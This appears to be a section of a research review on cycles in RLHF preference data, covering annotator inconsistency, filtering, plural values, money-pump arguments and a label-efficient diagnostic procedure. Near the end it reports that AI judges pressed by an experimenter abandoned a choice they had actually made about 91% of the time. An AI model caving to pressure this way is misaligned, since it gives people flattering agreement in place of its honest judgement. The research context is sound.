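The training experiments don't settle whether cycles belong in preference data. Some researchers treat cycles as measurement error and filter them out, while others see them as signs of conflicting values that developers should keep visible. Still others think many labels don't express a preference at all. The right treatment depends on the cycle's source, and a developer can usually keep the information behind a cycle without keeping the cycle.

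### Cycles as measurement error

Liu and colleagues treat cycles in an AI judge's choices mainly as random measurement errors. They argue that correct judgements support one another, since preferring A to B and B to C is evidence for preferring A to C. A judgement that contradicts many such chains is therefore more likely to be wrong, and deleting it should clean the data.

The results on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, are clearer than those on Arena-Hard. Qwen3-14B scored 8.06 on first turns after training on consensus rewards and 7.58 after training on win rates, and scores varied by only about 0.1 between runs. But training on Elo ratings, which are calculated from all the judgements, gave 7.87, so more than half of the gain was possible without removing any cycles.

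A developer can also filter cycles without believing they are all errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that human preferences are often intransitive, but they still correct or down-weight labels that both form cycles and contradict a reward model trained on human-checked data. They use a single score per response as an approximation and suggest that the same cleaned data could train a model that represents cycles.

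### Cycles as signs of plural values

Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives one response, not an average. If a model switches between orderings, its average ranking can look stable while different users get answers based on different values. Deleting the contradictory judgements would hide this inconsistency.

Human labels pose a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary reward models' scores for two responses was about as large when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's label. A reward model that predicted a range of scores was better at identifying the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

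In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, many of them borderline. The researchers treated disagreement as information about people's values, and found that models adapted to individual raters predicted harm ratings better than unadapted ones.

An inconsistent label does not necessarily reflect a value, since some of Chawla and colleagues' models also had several orderings on factual questions.

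### Whether a label expresses a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask what a label measures before deciding how to combine it with others. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. An annotator who guesses on all three pairs of a set of three responses can produce a cycle even though there is no value to preserve or true ranking to recover.

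They divide responses into four types. The examples and percentages below come from 44 cases in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. In each case, one person rated the same reply from the same model more than once, and the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | Example | Share of cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
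| Non-attitude: the annotator has no view but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the annotator misreads the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
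| Genuine preference, sometimes not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training and keep differences between people |

These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also used content type to classify each case, which partly explains why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes. They matched the prompt, reply and model but not the earlier conversation, and someone might reasonably give "You're welcome!" a lower score after bad advice.

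Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- **Time:** does the annotator give the same answer to the same item later?
- **Framing:** does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- **Order:** does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- **Related items:** does the annotator take a coherent position on questions about the same value?

None of these checks detects an annotator who consistently misreads the criterion. That requires interviews or comparisons between groups of annotators.

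In their second experiment, they applied the framing check to seven pairs of similar requests in PluriHarms. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent, but an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings for those two requests also differed by 15 points, so the rewording may have changed the meaning for many people. In each of the other four pairs, one request was more harmful, and annotators rated that request clearly less harmful 7.9% of the time.

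*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found another sign of unstable preferences. Fifty people compared AI responses and explained their choices, but on four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. However, the page didn't show the two responses side by side, and some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice had no basis.

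### What filtering did to harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings picked at random

A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all requests. Annotators with more consistent ratings tended to rate requests as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. In the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by 13.2 points.

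Its appendix implies smaller effects. When the researchers sampled five annotators at a time from the more consistent half, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. It changed on another 11 when they sampled from the less consistent half, and the reported figure seems to add the two together. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

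The measure is also questionable because it compares ratings of different requests, rather than repeated ratings of the same one. The PluriHarms requests range from harmless to dangerous, often within one theme. Someone who gives a safety question about self-harm a 10 and a request for methods a 90 will look less consistent than someone who gives both a 90. The filter could remove people who draw careful distinctions, which could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave harsher ratings.

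### Whether filtering silences people

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common ways of finding careless annotators on two datasets where the careless ones were already known. The methods often removed people who simply disagreed with the majority. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues removed half in their experiment. Above 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

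Most careless annotators answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. Someone who always answers "not harmful" would pass a test that repeats questions, while a thoughtful person torn between two considerations might fail it.

*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model designed to separate careless answers from systematic disagreement between groups. In simulations, it recovered the views of a minority that supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. But its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% as the share of careless answers rose from zero to 25%, and some items had too few minority annotators to distinguish carelessness from disagreement.

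Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing flagged annotators before excluding them, and they acknowledge that strict thresholds can discard valid preferences. In their statistical model, inconsistency varied over four times as much between harm themes as between annotators, and traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted it. So a developer might do better to rewrite or drop the questions that people answer inconsistently than to exclude annotators.

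### What annotators are there to do

Whether a developer may overrule a label also depends on the annotator's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review, provide evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks, or act as a representative group with authority to decide how the system behaves.

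Suppose majority votes on three responses form a cycle. If the annotators are applying company policy, the developer can resolve the cycle by clarifying the policy. If their votes are evidence of community opinion, the developer should record what share of people preferred each response. But if the annotators have authority to decide, the cycle is their collective decision, and deleting one of its three results overrules a majority.

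Coyne recommends assigning these roles separately for each quality. For example, a developer could treat accuracy labels as evidence about facts and give a representative group authority over how the model handles political topics.

### Recommendations by source

| Source of the cycle | Does it carry a preference? | What to do | What happens to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation order | No | Show both orders and combine the results | Disappears unless it has another cause |
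| Random error | No | Repeat close comparisons and record near-ties as ties | Disappears |
| Ambiguous prompt | Yes, but about different questions | State the missing fact or criterion | Becomes one ranking for each reading |
| Disagreement between people | Yes | Keep separate rankings and annotator identities | Appears only if the developer takes a majority vote |
| Trade-offs between qualities | Yes | Label each quality separately | Becomes one ranking for each quality |
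| Length and style | Only if users want it on reflection | Keep it as a stated quality or correct for it | Usually becomes a ranking |
| Several orderings in an AI judge | Possibly | Separate values from confusion about facts | Becomes separate rankings or disappears |
| Pooling different types of prompt | Yes | Report results for each type | Becomes one ranking for each type |

In most rows, the developer preserves the preferences but not the cycle. In the test cycles that Huang and colleagues constructed, the ratings on each single quality put the responses in order. The cycle appears only when someone combines results from different qualities and omits which quality decided each pair.

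The separate rankings also contain more information than the cycle. A developer can use the full rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo to work out every majority vote and reproduce the cycle, but can't recover the rankings from the cycle alone.

**Presentation order and random error.** Order effects are large enough to correct routinely. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people and AI judges rate advertising in chatbot responses, showed eight AI judges each comparison in both orders. The judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and the best judge did so 24.4% of the time.

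*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in more capable models, but more in models with a strong position bias. It counts cycles caused by position bias because a model's choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That makes sense for describing a model's behaviour, but the cause matters in training data, because combining the judgments from both presentation orders can remove the bias and leave the judge's other preferences intact.

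Random errors deserve the most attention on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs in a training set, one reward model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest 30% were reversed. Random errors would do less damage than reversing every label in a group, but the result suggests using repeat labels on close pairs. If neither response reliably wins across the repeats, labeling the pair a tie gives the reward model more information than deleting it.

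**Ambiguous prompts.** In the coffee example, the developer can add to the prompt that the user has high blood pressure. If the user's blood pressure is unknown, the developer can keep separate labels for healthy users and users with high blood pressure, or train the model to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes give a model a lower score for asking the user to clarify an unclear request, so the developer needs to tell the judges that a clarifying question can be the best response.

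Building separate rankings for people who disagree requires a record of who supplied each label. Demographic information is a poor substitute. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

The developer may still need one model for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how Nash-based training chooses a mix of responses instead of breaking a majority cycle arbitrarily. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, so nobody can gain influence by submitting duplicates. But choosing a mix is a decision about how to serve people who disagree, and the developer should record their rankings first.

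**Trade-offs between qualities.** Labelling accuracy, format and tone separately shows which quality decided a comparison. Someone still has to decide how much each quality matters, but they can do so openly and change the weights later without collecting new labels. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) proposes a training method that works with several qualities at once and doesn't assume the responses can be ranked in a single order. The method also allows for cycles within one quality, which separate labels can't remove.

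**Length and style.** People may pick a longer response because it looks thorough, then wish it were shorter when they try to use it. To test for this, a developer could tell annotators that two responses contain the same information and ask whether they still prefer the longer one. If they do, the preference is real, and the developer can label length as a separate quality. If they don't, the developer should correct for the bias toward length.

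Random error may also make a length bias worse. When Wu reversed half of the labels in a training set, which left no information about quality, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

If an AI judge follows several orderings on questions with known answers, a developer should correct or replace it for that task. On moral questions, the orderings may correspond to values that different users hold, but the developer needs to check this against people's choices. Coherence alone is not a sufficient reason to include an AI judge's ordering in the training data.

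Asking the model is less reliable. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment that shows a language model a cycle in its own choices and asks whether it would change them. A model that agrees to remove the cycle may only be complying, because Wu found that when an experimenter pressed AI judges to abandon a choice they had actually made, the typical judge did so 91% of the time.

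### One careful person with a stable cycle

The hardest case is an annotator who understands the question, applies one standard, gives the same answers whichever response is shown first, and still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her cycle contains no error to remove, and separating the data by annotator or by interpretation of the question would not resolve it.

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste a difference of one lump, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three, to keep her sugar down. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three because it's sweeter.

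Suppose she has the cup with one lump, and a dealer offers to exchange it for the one with three. She accepts. He then offers the cup with two lumps for the one with three, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers the original cup for the one with two lumps plus a small fee. She accepts, and now has the cup she started with and less money. The dealer can then start again.

She can avoid this by thinking ahead. If she accepts two lumps, she will later pay to return to one. She would rather keep three lumps than have one lump and less money, so she stops after the first exchange and loses nothing.

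A different sequence of offers defeats this strategy. The dealer tells her the whole plan in advance:

1. She can pay a small fee to keep the cup with one lump, and the offers end.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange it for two lumps, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange it for three lumps or keep one lump for free.

At the last step she would take three lumps over one. So at the second step she is in effect choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. That makes the first step a choice between two lumps and one lump minus the fee, so she pays the fee. She could have kept the same cup for free by refusing every offer.

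*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) addresses a weakness in earlier money pumps that could also exploit people who think ahead. Those pumps required a person to keep trusting her future rationality even after making an irrational choice. The sequence above requires that trust only as long as she hasn't made an irrational choice.

One reply is that she could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan, though this means turning down a cup she prefers at the last step. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit such a person, and also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

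She could also say that paying for a cup she might have kept for free is a different and worse outcome than having that cup with less money. She could then refuse the first offer without contradicting her preferences. Gustafsson replies that if people can redescribe outcomes without limit, no pattern of choices could count as inconsistent.

An annotator isn't trading with a dealer, so she loses no money by having cyclic preferences. But a language model has to give some response, and whichever of the three responses in the cycle it gives, she prefers another. Even if the money pump argument proves that her preferences are irrational, it doesn't identify which of the three preferences she should give up, so it neither helps choose a response nor justifies deleting a preference at random.

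The developer can show the annotator the cycle and ask whether she wants to change an answer. If she does, she has endorsed the resulting ranking. If she doesn't, the developer can ask her to choose from all three responses at once, which is closer to what the model has to do, and store that choice with the three original labels. If she says any of them would be fine, a mix is reasonable. This is the one case where a developer has good reason to preserve the cycle.

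### A diagnostic order for dataset builders

A developer can test for the causes one at a time, starting with the checks that need the fewest labels. The table gives the number of labels each check needs for three responses to one prompt.

| Step | Extra labels | Running total | What it rules out if the cycle remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have one judge compare all three pairs | 3 | 3 | A cycle assembled from different people's labels |
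| Swap the order of each pair | 3 | 6 | Position bias as the only cause |
| Repeat each pair four more times in each order | 24 | 30 | Random error and random switching between rankings |
| Fix the reading in three versions of the prompt | 18 | 48 | The ambiguity that the developer suspected |
| Have four more people compare all pairs in both orders | 24 | 72 | Disagreement, if each person has the same cycle |
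| Show the first judge the cycle and ask for a choice from all three | 1 | 73 | A cycle that the judge would give up on reflection |

A developer who only wants to find cycles can skip the last comparison in the triads that Jahan and colleagues treat as untestable. If the judge is transitive and the responses are in random order, this lowers the average number of labels per triad from 3 to 2.33. A developer who wants the full ranking still needs all three comparisons.

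The developer should **swap the order** of each pair before repeating comparisons, because repeats in the same order don't reveal position bias. If the judge reports probabilities, the developer may be able to skip the swap for pairs where the judge is confident. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's test of JEV, 58% of the pairs (15,965) had a probability above 85%, and swapping the order changed only about one of those verdicts. Other judges may be less well calibrated, so the developer should first check a sample of the confident answers.

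Repeating the comparisons gives eight new answers per pair. The developer should count only these, because the earlier answers were used to pick the triad. A reasonable rule is to accept the cycle if the expected response wins at least seven of the eight comparisons on every pair. If one pair is a toss-up, the triad will pass at most 3.5% of the time. A judge that switches at random between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB will pass less than 1% of the time. A judge with a real cycle that picks the expected response 95% of the time on each pair will pass 84% of the time.

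That many repeats suits an AI judge better than a person. For people, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. To learn about cycles, a developer should repeat whole triads instead of scattered pairs.

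To fix how the judge reads the coffee question, the developer would use three versions of it. Two would each state one of the health conditions, and the third, a control, would state the user's home town. Each version would need six labels. The developer can similarly test for a trade-off by asking the judge about one quality at a time, which takes another six labels per quality. If the labels for each quality form a ranking, the cycle came from how the judge combined the qualities.

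Developers should compare choices within and between annotators to find where a cycle comes from. If each person has a ranking and only the majority votes form a cycle, the developer should keep the individual rankings and not combine the votes. If one person's choices form a cycle and everyone else's are transitive, the cycle comes from that person's choices. Five people are enough to tell these cases apart within the panel, but not to establish that a majority cycle exists in the wider population.

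The developer needs to decide only about the cycles that remain after every earlier step. If the judge is an AI model, its answer deserves less weight, and the developer may prefer to ask people which response they want.

Few triads will need all 73 labels. Suppose a developer collects 3,000 labels on 1,000 triads, and 30 of the triads contain a cycle. If 15 cycles remain after the swap, five after repetition and two after the fixed readings, the checks add about 590 labels, or 20%.

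Checking only the observed cycles is enough to clean a dataset, but not to estimate how often stable cycles occur, because random errors can hide cycles as well as create them. To estimate that frequency, the developer should put a random sample of triads through the first three steps, whether or not they appear cyclic. A sample of 100 triads would take 3,000 labels.
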